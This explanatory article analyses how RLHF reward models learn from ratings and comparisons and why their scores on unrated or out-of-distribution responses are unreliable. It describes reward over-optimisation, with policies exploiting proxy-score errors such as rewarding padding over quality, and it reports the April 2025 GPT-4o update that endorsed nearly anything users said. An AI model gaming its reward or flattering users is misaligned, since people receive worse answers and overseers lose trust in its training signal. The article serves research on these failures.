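# Partial Feedback in RLHF Reward Models and Unreliable Scores on Out-of-Distribution Responses

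## How does RLHF train and use a reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write answers that people prefer. People judge a sample of the model's responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those judgments to give any response a numerical score. The language model then trains against these scores. Developers need the reward model because human judgment is slow and expensive, while reinforcement learning needs a score for every response the language model generates. People can label only a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so the reward model has to extrapolate to score the rest. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the LLaMa models, which pick each token (a word or a fragment of one) from a vocabulary of 32,000, allowing about 10⁴⁵ different strings of only ten tokens.

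### The three stages

The standard RLHF recipe took shape at OpenAI. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used it to train models that summarise Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) extended it to general instructions and produced InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of GPT-3. A later survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), still presents the same sequence of stages as standard.

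Training starts with supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the language model learns to imitate them. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts, some of which labellers wrote. The fine-tuned model serves as the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is the model in training, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

Next, the developers sample several responses to each prompt and ask people to label them. A label can be a rating of one response, such as a number from 1 to 5 or a thumbs up, or a comparison, which records the response a person prefers out of two to the same prompt. The InstructGPT team hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank four to nine responses at a time. Ranking four responses yields six comparisons and ranking nine yields 36, so the team could collect many labels with little effort,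 though the labels from each ranking all concern the same few responses. Most of the labelled responses came from the supervised models, and only some came from models already trained with reinforcement learning.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, during which no person looks at the responses. InstructGPT's dataset for this stage held 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores the complete response, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. Developers can then repeat the process, labelling responses from the new policy and retraining the reward model on them.

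RLHF worked well enough to change how companies build assistants. In a study by Ouyang and colleagues, labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

### From language model to scorer

A language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and its last layer turns the hidden state into a probability for each possible next token. To make a reward model, developers remove that last layer and put in its place one with a single output. Liu and colleagues write the score as

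r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y)

where x is the prompt, y the response, φ the hidden state at the end of the response (4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA) and η a list of weights of the same length. Stiennon and colleagues began with random weights in the new layer and took everything else from their fine-tuned model, so the scorer inherited what that model had already learned about language. Training then adjusts the whole network, the old layers included.

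This design was still in use in 2025, when *HelpSteer3-Preference* released human preference data along with reward models built the same way on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The network returns a score for any text, however unfamiliar, and the score alone doesn't show whether the training data included many similar labelled responses or none.

### The two training losses

With ratings, training is ordinary regression. If a person gave response y the rating s, the loss is the squared error

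(r(x, y) − s)²

summed over all the rated responses. A score of 3.5 for a response with a rating of 4 adds 0.25 to the loss.

Comparisons contain no number to aim at, so the developers have to assume something about how a preference arises from scores. Nearly all of them assume the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a person prefers response a to response b as

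P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made.

Suppose the reward model scores two responses 2 and 1. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a rater will pick the higher-scored response. The loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, if the rater does, and −log 0.27, or about 1.31, if the rater picks the other response. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap has magnitude 0.27 for the expected label and 0.73 for the unexpected one, so the unexpected label pushes the scores almost three times as hard. Some datasets also record the strength of each preference. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) multiplies the loss by that strength, so a preference of strength three raises the loss of 0.31 to 0.94.

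Scores of 102 and 101 would have given the same probabilities, because the formula uses only the gap between the scores. The zero point is therefore a convention, and Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting all scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

It is unclear whether ratings or comparisons train better reward models, even though comparisons are popular. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) trained models on two datasets that cover the same responses, one with ratings and one with preferences. The regression models trained on ratings performed much better than the models trained on preferences. However, the datasets were not quite equivalent, because the preference dataset leaves out pairs that annotators could not tell apart. Earlier work on models of around 70 billion parameters had also found that the two methods performed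 about equally well.

### Optimising against the score

The policy could simply maximise its average score. In practice developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and the objective becomes expected proxy reward minus β times KL divergence:

E(r(x, y)) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the reference policy, and E is the average over prompts and the policy's responses. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the policy's responses, measured in nats. If the policy is ten times as likely as the reference policy to write a response, the log ratio is 2.3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty lowers the response's score by 0.23.

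Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single style of answer, and it keeps responses from straying too far from those in the reward model's training data. The second reason implies that, from early on, researchers designed the method expecting scores to become less reliable further from the labelled responses.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the objective's exact solution as π(y|x) proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). When β is 0.5, one extra point of score multiplies a response's odds relative to the other responses by e², about 7.4, even if the point comes from an error in the reward model.

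Best-of-n is a simpler way to use the same scores. The developer samples n responses from the reference policy, scores them all and keeps the highest. Nothing trains, but the surviving responses follow a new distribution, and researchers usually compute its distance from the reference policy as

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from ranking all possible responses by score. For a sampled response, u is the share of the reference policy's probability on responses ranked at or below it. For a single sample, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, its density is n·u^(n−1), which is concentrated near 1. The KL divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the single-sample distribution is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) over best-of-n samples, or log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That last average is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n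 − 1)/n.

It gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. The distance grows so slowly with n that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed n = 60,000 to reach 10 nats in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

The formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has only two possible responses, each with probability one half. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, but the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The two agree closely when each response is so improbable that the n samples contain no repeats, which is generally true of long answers but not of answers to yes-or-no questions. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning requires far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable gain in reward, so KL divergence is a good measure of progress within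 one method but a poor way to compare the two.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and over-optimisation

The proxy reward is the score from the learned reward model. The gold reward is the standard the proxy stands in for, which is ultimately human judgment. Collecting new human judgments at every training step would be too expensive, so many experiments use a larger reward model as the gold standard and treat its scores as the truth. Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter gold model to label pairs of responses, trained smaller proxy models on those labels, and measured both rewards during optimisation.

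Over-optimisation occurs when proxy reward keeps rising while gold reward stalls or falls. Stiennon and colleagues observed this with human labellers as the gold standard, finding that light optimisation improved the summaries but further optimisation made them worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes the same effect beyond a certain KL budget.

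Over-optimisation is different from overfitting, which is a fault in how a model fits its training data. An overfitted reward model does well on the comparisons it trained on and worse on held-out comparisons from the same source. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their comparisons into one pool, where each response appeared in several pairs, their reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons from one prompt together, and held-out accuracy improved. Held-out comparisons can reveal overfitting, but they don't guard against over-optimisation because they usually come from the same policies as the training comparisons. A reward model can do well on them and still give inaccurate scores to the responses that a later policy writes.

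Researchers describe the underlying fault in different ways. In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, Lambert calls it a measurement problem, not a generalisation problem, because the policy truly gets better at the proxy while the proxy diverges from what users want. Chaudhari and colleagues consider a failure of generalisation a primary cause, since labels cover so few responses that the reward model assigns wrong scores to the rest. These descriptions can both be true, because Lambert's concerns the policy and Chaudhari and colleagues' concerns the reward model, but they suggest different remedies. Labelling the new responses should help a reward model that lacked data, but would do little for one that accurately reproduces a bias in its raters.

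An episode from April 2025 looks more like rater bias. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that endorsed nearly anything users told it, and withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert's summary of OpenAI's account, the update's training had included a reward model built on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its offline benchmark results had looked good.

### Where learned reward models are still in use

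Much reinforcement learning on language models now uses verifiable rewards, where a program checks the response directly against a known maths answer or test cases for code. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using such checks for maths and code, and a learned reward model for tasks with no definite right answer, such as creative writing. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) still used learned reward models for general requests. The developers trained one to score helpfulness on 66,000 preference pairs, which they generated by prompting DeepSeek-V3. They trained another to distinguish safe from unsafe responses, using individually labelled responses to 106,000 prompts. The survey by Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, similarly describes RLHF as effective for broad qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness but poorly suited to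 multi-step reasoning.

A reward can also come from a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a given prompt. A language model judges the response on each criterion, and a weighted sum of the verdicts becomes the reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats a programmatic check as the special case of a rubric with one criterion. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), recent technical reports point to rubric-guided rewards in large-scale training, alongside programmatic rewards and generative reward models, which write a critique before giving a score. Rubrics show the basis for a score, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that they depend strongly on the quality of the judging model.

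## What does a human label tell the reward model, and what does it leave out?

A rating gives direct information about one response, and a comparison gives it about two. The reward model has to infer everything else. Research on multi-armed bandits has precise terms for this situation. In a bandit problem, an algorithm repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown payoffs and tries to maximize its total payoff. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", whose payouts a gambler has to learn by playing. In RLHF, the actions are the possible responses to a prompt, and the payoff is how good a person thinks the chosen response is.

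### Full, bandit and duelling feedback

Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, A, B, C and D, and a careful rater would score them 4, 3, 5 and 1 out of 5.

With full feedback, the algorithm receives the payoff of every action after each round, including the actions it did not choose. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of the stock market, where an investor can look up every share's price the next day, not only the prices of shares in the portfolio. One round of full feedback on the prompt would reveal all four ratings.

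With bandit feedback, the algorithm receives only the payoff of the action it chose. Seldin's example is medicine, where a doctor gives a patient one treatment and never finds out how the same patient would have done on another. If the rater sees only response B, the result is a score of 3 for B and no score for A, C or D.

With duelling-bandit feedback, the algorithm chooses two actions and learns which one won. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) models the winner as random, with some probability for each pair of actions. In *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, Busa-Fekete (2018) describes such comparisons as weaker information than numerical payoffs, to be used where numbers are hard to get.

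| Feedback | Responses shown | Result | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Any | A 4, B 3, C 5, D 1 | Nothing |
| Bandit | B | B 3 | A, C and D |
| Duelling | A and B | A wins | The levels of A and B, the size of the gap, and everything about C and D |

C is the best response, but neither the bandit round nor the duelling round gives any sign of it.

The literature uses the term "partial feedback" in more than one sense. Broadly, it means any feedback that covers only the responses shown, which includes both ratings and comparisons. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, reserves it for cases between bandit and full feedback. In one of his examples, a shop offers a song at some price. If the customer buys, the shop can conclude that the customer would also have bought at any lower price, because a known rule connects the prices. A reward model has to learn from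 data how the rating of one piece of text relates to the rating of another, because no such rule connects them.

### A classification label settles every option

In ordinary supervised learning, a single label provides full feedback, meaning that it determines the loss of every possible prediction. If a photograph's correct label is "cat" and there are a thousand categories, "cat" has a loss of zero and each of the other 999 has a loss of one. In the bandit setting, the loss is known only for the prediction the system actually made. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) treats this as the basic difference between the two settings.

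The known answer to a maths problem works like a classification label, because a program can check any response against it. A human-written reference translation works in roughly the same way, since a program can measure how closely any translation matches it. But a rating of 3 for response B provides no way to score response A.

### A rating fixes a level

A rating does give an absolute level. If a person gives B a 3 and the reward model also scores it 3, the squared error is zero. Adding 1 to every score would raise the error to 1, so the rating fixes B's score at a particular point on the scale. If two people rate A and C separately, the developers can still subtract one rating from the other, provided that the raters use the scale in the same way.

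The level applies only to the response as a whole. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) point out that a rating of a machine translation doesn't show where the mistakes are or what a correct translation looks like. A 3 for B could mean that every sentence is mediocre or that one serious error spoils an otherwise very good answer. These two readings imply different scores for other responses that share some of B's sentences.

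### A comparison fixes a difference

A comparison gives no level at all. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the gap between two scores for the same prompt. Take any reward model r and add to its scores a constant c(x), which can be different for every prompt x. The predicted probability that a person prefers a to b becomes

σ((r(x, a) + c(x)) − (r(x, b) + c(x))) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

The constant c(x) cancels, so its value doesn't affect the loss. A reward model trained only on comparisons could therefore score every answer to one prompt around 50 and every answer to another around −50 without any penalty. The labels alone don't make its scores comparable across prompts.

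The choice of constant matters little when the policy is choosing among responses to one prompt. Best-of-n keeps the same response whatever the constant is. In the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, the constant multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are normalised.

One comparison also gives little information about how much better the preferred response is. If 73% of many raters prefer A to B, the best-fitting score gap is 1. If a single rater compares them once and picks A, the loss for that pair keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap is best. In practice, the network can't fit each pair separately, and patterns across thousands of other comparisons limit the gap.

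### The comparison graph

The responses to a prompt can be drawn as points on a graph, with a line between any two that a person compared. If a path of lines connects two responses, the labels determine the difference between their scores, which is the sum of the differences along the path. For example, if A scores 1 point higher than B and B scores 0.5 higher than C, the model has to score A 1.5 higher than C, and so predict an 82% preference for A, even if nobody compared A with C. This relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption that each response has a single score. Many duelling-bandit algorithms don't make this assumption and allow A to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A.

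Now suppose that people compared only A with B and C with D:

A —— B  C —— D

No chain of comparisons connects A and B to C and D. The true scores for A, B, C and D are 4, 3, 5 and 1, so A leads B by 1 and C leads D by 4. Scores of 4, 3, 2 and −2 have the same gaps and therefore the same loss, but they rank C, the best response, below both A and B. This error matters because all four responses answer the same prompt. With β at 0.5, the true scores multiply the odds of C relative to A by e², about 7.4, while the alternative scores multiply them by e⁻⁴, about 0.02. Comparing B with C would help, but having more raters compare the same two pairs would not.

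Comparisons among n responses determine n − k independent differences, where k is the number of disconnected groups the comparisons form. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs but constrains only eight independent differences, whereas nine ratings would fix nine levels. The number of pairs therefore overstates the information in a ranking, though Chaudhari and colleagues count it as an advantage that ranking N responses yields N(N − 1)/2 training pairs while rating them yields only N training points. They argue more persuasively that comparisons are probably easier for people to make, because the worse response gives them a baseline.

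Every unrated response is an isolated point on this graph, including each new response that the policy writes during reinforcement learning. The labels alone don't constrain its score, so the score depends on how the reward model generalises. The model uses the same weights for all text, so a response whose hidden state resembles that of A will score about the same as A.

### Where the bandit analogy fails

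A bandit algorithm starts with the same gaps in its data but can fill them. It chooses an action, receives a payoff and uses it to choose again. If it overestimates D's score as 5, it will try D, receive a lower rating and correct the estimate. It can also benefit from exploring, which means trying actions that look worse than the current best in case they turn out to be better. Seldin notes that such an algorithm builds its own training set, so it gets no data on the actions it doesn't try.

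Developers usually fit a reward model once, to labels they have already collected. During reinforcement learning, the policy tries new responses, but the reward model scores them, not a person. If the reward model wrongly gives response D a 5, the policy will write D more often and get a 5 each time. Only a new round of human labels could reveal the mistake.

Seldin calls this style of learning batch learning. Its usual guarantees require new data to come from the same distribution as the training data, and he warns that they no longer apply when using the predictions changes what is being predicted. For example, a model might predict network congestion from past traffic, but its predictions stop being valid once operators use them to reroute traffic. Reward models have a similar problem because their purpose is to change which responses the policy writes.

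### Learning from logged bandit feedback

RLHF more closely matches the problem that Swaminathan and Joachims call batch learning from logged bandit feedback. They had in mind search engines, advertising and news recommendation, where a running system logs what each user asked for, what it showed and how the user reacted. The aim is to learn a better system from the log without running new experiments. In RLHF, the labelled dataset is the log, and the system that produced it is the policy that wrote the labelled responses, usually the reference policy.

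Swaminathan and Joachims point out that such data is biased, because it over-represents whatever the old system favoured, and incomplete, because it has no feedback on anything the old system didn't show. A larger log from the same system reduces random error but may leave both faults in place. If the old system never showed some of the options, one can easily construct cases where learning stays suboptimal however long the log becomes. In the four-response example, a log that contains only A and B is the same whether C deserves a 5 or a 1.

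Most responses are so improbable that they would never appear in a real dataset, even though a language model that samples freely gives every response some probability and an infinite log would in principle cover them all. Swaminathan and Joachims say that what matters most is how well the old system explored the good options.

There are two main ways to learn from such a log. One is to fit a model that predicts the feedback for unseen options and then treat its predictions as real feedback, which is essentially what RLHF does. Swaminathan and Joachims dismissed this approach, citing a 2009 result that it generalises poorly. That judgment predates large pre-trained language models, which give the predictor far more to generalise from, so we can't assume it holds for RLHF.

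Swaminathan and Joachims's own method reweights the logged results by how likely the new system is to make the same choices, without using a feedback model. In the basic version of the estimate, anything outside the log contributes a loss of zero. If real losses are positive, zero is the best possible value, so the method favours a system that avoids everything in the log. They fixed this by shifting the losses to run from −1 to 0, which makes zero the worst value. The shift changes how the method treats untested options but adds no data about them.

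### Early tests in machine translation

Researchers in machine translation studied these problems before RLHF became standard for language models. They were interested in learning from ratings because a bilingual reader can rate a translation much faster than write one. Nguyen and colleagues calculated that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible twenty-token outputs, and the system gets a rating for exactly one of them.

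Nguyen and colleagues simulated human raters by distorting BLEU, an automatic score for how closely a translation matches a human reference. Their system translated about 165,000 sentences from TED talks and received one score for each translation as it was produced, so this was true bandit learning. After one pass, BLEU on unseen test sentences rose by 1.8 points for German to English and 0.9 for Chinese to English. The average score of the translations made during training rose by 2.8 and 1.1 points. Noise as large as the variation among real raters cut those training gains by about 30%. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 still left a gain of at least a point. Coarse and noisy labels were therefore usable when every new translation got one.

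They could not get reasonable results from a model that predicted the value of every possible next word. One reason they gave was that such models often overestimate the value of rarely chosen words. They did not isolate that cause, and the model also lacked the reference translations and word-by-word rewards that had helped it in earlier work.

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, used real people and a fixed log, a setup much closer to RLHF. They took 400 pairs of German-to-English translations of TED talks. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time on a five-point scale, and fourteen others compared the two translations in each pair. Some items appeared twice to check whether each rater was consistent. Kreutzer and colleagues then trained one reward estimator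 on the ratings by regression and another on the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. They used each estimator to train the translation system.

| | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters (α) | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Raters' agreement with themselves (α) | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Estimator's rank correlation with translation quality | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| BLEU after training (27.0 before) | 28.1 | 27.8 |

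Krippendorff's α measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Ratings and comparisons were about equally reliable, and the difference in self-agreement was not statistically significant. However, Kreutzer and colleagues could correct ratings for harsh and lenient raters by standardising each person's scores, which raised agreement between raters to 0.28. Comparisons can't be corrected this way, and when a rater had no preference, the label did not show whether both translations were good or both were bad.

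Ratings also produced the better estimator, although both correlations are low. Rater noise is unlikely to explain the gap, because it was just as wide when Kreutzer and colleagues replaced the human labels with clean ones computed from BLEU (0.26 for ratings and 0.13 for comparisons). One possible reason is that the ratings placed 800 translations on one scale, while the comparisons formed 400 disconnected pairs and determined only the difference within each pair. Kreutzer and colleagues suspected, however, that overfitting to so little data lowered the correlations, especially for comparisons.

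The experiment also gives a rough estimate of how much extrapolation helped. Training directly on the logged ratings, which reinforces only translations that people had rated, raised BLEU by 0.5 points. Using an estimator trained on the ratings, which could also score new translations, raised it by 1.1 points. Some of the improvement may have come from 90,000 extra translations with automatic scores, which Kreutzer and colleagues added to the estimator's training data to prevent overfitting.

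Full feedback helped much more. BLEU rose by 5.5 points when the system received a clean, reference-based score for every translation it produced. It rose by only 1.2 points with an estimator trained on clean scores for the 800 logged translations, along with the extra data. Kreutzer and colleagues expected the estimator to be less reliable on unfamiliar text, so they kept the system's sampling conservative to keep its translations close to the estimator's training data.

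## Why can the same labels fit very different scores for unrated responses?

A reward model is trained to reproduce the labels, but many functions reproduce them equally well, and these functions can give different scores to every response that nobody labelled. Chaudhari and colleagues make this argument in general terms, starting from the generous assumption that developers can recover the exact reward each response deserves from its label. Training the reward model is then a regression on prompts, responses and their true rewards.

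The regression is underdetermined, meaning that more than one function fits the labels. Changing the true reward function's value for one unrated response from 1 to 100 gives a function that still fits the labels perfectly, and the same is true for any other unrated response. Almost all of the functions that fit the labels therefore give the wrong score to at least one unrated response.

Chaudhari and colleagues use two ratios to measure how little the labels cover:

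κ (context coverage) = labelled prompts / possible prompts

ρ (output coverage) = labelled responses / possible responses to the labelled prompts

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, responses of twenty tokens. InstructGPT's labellers ranked at most nine responses to a prompt, so ρ would be about 10⁻⁸⁹ even if every response were that short. A million labels per prompt would raise it only to about 10⁻⁸⁴. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that reward models often give wrong scores to responses they haven't seen when the ratio is this small.

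### Unrated and out-of-distribution responses

The two ratios are just as small when reward models work well, so they cannot explain these failures alone. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained reward models from six language models on comparisons between solutions to maths problems. On average, the reward models picked the better response in 97.1% of held-out maths comparisons but only 50.5% of general chat and programming comparisons, about the same as guessing. κ and ρ were identical in both tests, since they depend only on the training labels.

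Opinion polls work for a similar reason. A random poll of 1,000 voters has a margin of error of about three percentage points, whether the population is a city of one million or a country of 300 million. Its accuracy depends far more on whether the people polled resemble the rest of the population than on what share of it they make up. Likewise, if the labelled responses are a random sample from the reference policy, they provide evidence about new, unrated responses from that policy.

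A response is out-of-distribution if it is rare or absent under the distribution that supplied the labelled responses. A fresh sample from the reference policy is therefore unrated but not out-of-distribution. Chaudhari and colleagues treat "unseen" and "out-of-distribution" as the same, although they say that performance also depends on how well the model generalises. Their count of possible responses also includes a vast number of random strings that no sensible policy would generate, and wrong scores for those strings do little harm.

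"Rare" has to refer to the kind of response, because the exact wording of almost any long response has a tiny probability. An ordinary summary of a Reddit post is familiar because it resembles other summaries, even if nobody has written its exact sentences before. Whether a reward model can benefit from that resemblance depends on how it represents responses, and the simplest possible reward model can't benefit at all.

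### A separate score for every response

Suppose the reward model is a table with one number per response. An unrated response keeps the score it had before training, and the score of a response with a single label depends entirely on that label. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) uses such a table to show how wrong the score of a rarely compared response can be. In its example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons between responses 1 and 2, but only one between responses 1 and 3. Under the Bradley-Terry model, response 1 has a 73% chance of winning each comparison.

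The 1,000 comparisons give a good estimate. Response 1 wins about 731 of them, so the estimated gap is log(731/269), or 1.0, with a standard error of only 0.07. The single comparison gives a poor estimate, because the fit to one result keeps improving as the winner's lead grows. If response 1 wins, its estimated lead over response 3 is infinite, which is far too large but puts the two in the right order. With probability 0.27, response 3 wins instead and gets the infinite lead. It then ranks first, so a policy that maximises the score will always choose it and earn a true reward of 0 instead of 1.

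More labels help if each pair keeps a fixed share of the comparisons, because the estimates then converge to the true rewards. However, Zhu and colleagues prove that for any number of comparisons n above 500, there is a three-response problem with at least a 9% chance of an arbitrarily large excess loss on new comparisons. In their construction, each comparison has a 1/n chance of being between one rare pair of responses. That pair appears exactly once with probability of about 0.37, and the worse response wins that comparison with probability 0.27, so the chance of both is about 0.10.

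Language models resemble this construction more than the case of fixed shares, because new labels usually come with new responses. The risk also grows with the number of rarely compared responses. If ten responses with a true reward of 0 are each compared with response 1 once, the chance that at least one of them wins is 1 − 0.73¹⁰, or about 96%.

Stopping training early prevents infinite scores, which arise only if training runs to convergence. Zhu and colleagues show that when all scores start equal, one gradient step makes each response's score proportional to its wins minus its losses. After an upset in the three-response example, these differences are about 461, −462 and 1, so response 1 is still far ahead. This may help explain why developers often train reward models for only one pass over the data. However, one step can leave the scores far from their true values.

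Their remedy, iterative data smoothing, allows longer training by changing the labels as well as the scores. Each label starts at 1 if response a won and 0 if response b won. After each pass over the data, the algorithm moves the label towards the reward model's own prediction:

new label = (1 − λ) · old label + λ · σ(r(a) − r(b))

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how fast the labels change. When a pair has many comparisons, its scores reach the correct gap before its labels change much. With only one comparison, the scores barely move while the label drifts towards one half, where it no longer pushes equal scores apart. In the example, the scores end up near 0.5, −0.5 and 0, and response 1 ranks highest regardless of which response won the single comparison.

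Zhu and colleagues describe an implicit penalty on rarely compared responses, but it would be more accurate to say that such responses stay near their starting score. A terrible response with only one comparison would also stay near 0, above response 2. The algorithm also has to stop at the right time, because in their analysis its only stationary point is a score gap of zero and a label of one half, even for pairs with thousands of comparisons.

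In simulations with 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 responses, the smoothing method led the policy to the best response, while standard training over-optimised. These simulations used only one random seed. Other experiments used neural reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on labels from a 6-billion-parameter gold model. Standard training began to overfit after one or two passes over the data, and the policy over-optimised within a few thousand steps. With smoothing, the test loss kept falling and the gold reward kept rising.

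The explanation for the table may not carry over to the neural networks. The neural experiments set λ to 0.7, compared with 0.001 in the simulations, so the labels of every pair changed quickly. Zhu and colleagues attribute over-optimisation mainly to random variation in the labels, but they accept that bias may also contribute. Reward models can also make serious errors without any upsets.

### Scores built from shared features

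Suppose a reward model scores each response as w₁ · quality + w₂ · length. Raters care only about quality, and the true weights are w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0. In every training comparison, one response is one unit better and one unit longer than the other, so the predicted score gap is always w₁ + w₂. With enough of these labels, training can determine that the sum is 2, but no number of them can determine how to divide it between quality and length.

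| Weights (quality, length) | Gap on every training pair | Score for 3 units of quality | Score for 10 units of padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), the true weights | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| (3, −1) | 2 | 9 | −10 |

Gradient descent from zero learns (1, 1). Each step changes the weights by a multiple of the feature difference, which is (1, 1), so the two weights stay equal as their sum approaches 2. The model then scores ten units of padding above three units of quality. It gives the better response a 0.1% chance of winning, while the true chance is 99.8%. A held-out test from the same source would not reveal the error, because the model's predictions are exactly right for every pair with a feature difference of (1, 1).

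The learned weights here depend as much on the starting point as on the labels. If training had started from (1, −1), the same steps would have led to (2, 0), the true weights. Chaudhari and colleagues describe reward modelling as a search for the most probable parameters, based on how well they fit the labels and on a prior preference for some parameters over others. They note that this preference can come from the training procedure itself (implicit regularisation). All four rows of the table fit the labels equally well, so the choice between them can only come from such a preference.

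### How the error depends on the training comparisons

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give a bound on the error of linear reward models. It uses the covariance matrix of the training comparisons:

Σ = (1/n) · (d₁d₁ᵀ + … + dₙdₙᵀ)

where dᵢ is the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison i. With probability at least 1 − δ, and under some regularity conditions, the learned weights ŵ and the true weights w* satisfy

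‖ŵ − w*‖_Σ ≤ C · √((k + log(1/δ)) / n)

where k is the number of features, C is a constant, and ‖e‖_Σ means √(eᵀΣe). This norm counts an error in the weights only to the extent that it would affect comparisons like those in the training data. In the example, the weights are off by (−1, 1), but that changes none of the training gaps, so the norm of the error is zero.

For a new pair of responses with feature difference v, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality turns this into a limit on the error in the score gap:

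error in score gap ≤ √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) · C · √((k + log(1/δ)) / n)

Quadrupling the number of labels roughly halves the second square root. The first is the norm of v under the inverse data covariance and depends on which pair the model is scoring. It is small if many training comparisons differ in the direction of v, and large if few do. If none do, Σ has no inverse and the bound gives no limit.

Suppose now that 1% of the comparisons have a difference of (1, −1), so the better response is shorter. The first square root is about 1 for a new pair with a difference of (1, 1), 10 for a pair with a difference of (1, −1), and about 65 for the comparison of three units of quality with ten units of padding. Lowering the limit for the (1, −1) pair to that of the (1, 1) pair would take about 100 times as many labels with the same mix.

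The bound does not include the number of possible responses, κ, or ρ. For a linear model, it lets us define "out-of-distribution" fairly precisely, as the extent to which a pair's responses differ in ways that responses in the training pairs rarely did. But the bound assumes that the true reward is linear in features that stay fixed, and Zhu and colleagues note that InstructGPT's features changed during reward training. The bound is also only an upper limit, and the actual error can be much smaller with a lucky starting point.

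Early stopping and smoothing can also keep the model from learning from the rare comparisons. At the start of training, the push in the (1, −1) direction is 99 times weaker than the push in the (1, 1) direction, so a short run leaves the two weights nearly equal. At weights of (1, 1), the model gives each response in a (1, −1) pair a 50% chance of winning. Smoothing would tend to move the labels of those pairs towards 50% and so erase the only evidence that separates quality from length. A rare comparison can be a random upset or the most informative label in the dataset, and a method based only on rarity will treat both the same way.

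### What pretrained features contribute

A neural reward model uses the numbers in its hidden state in place of "quality" and "length". These numbers come largely from pretraining, whereas the weights of the final layer depend entirely on the preference data, as *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) points out.

Razin and colleagues worked out how one comparison affects the score of an unseen response when the hidden states stay fixed. After one small gradient step,

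change in score = η · (1 − p) · h · (h₊ − h₋)

Here η is the step size and p is the probability the model gave the rater's choice. The hidden states of the unseen, preferred and rejected responses are h, h₊ and h₋. The unseen response's score rises if h is more aligned with h₊ than with h₋. Its exact words affect this change only through h. Pretrained models tend to give similar hidden states to texts with similar meanings, so a label on one response also affects the scores of its paraphrases.

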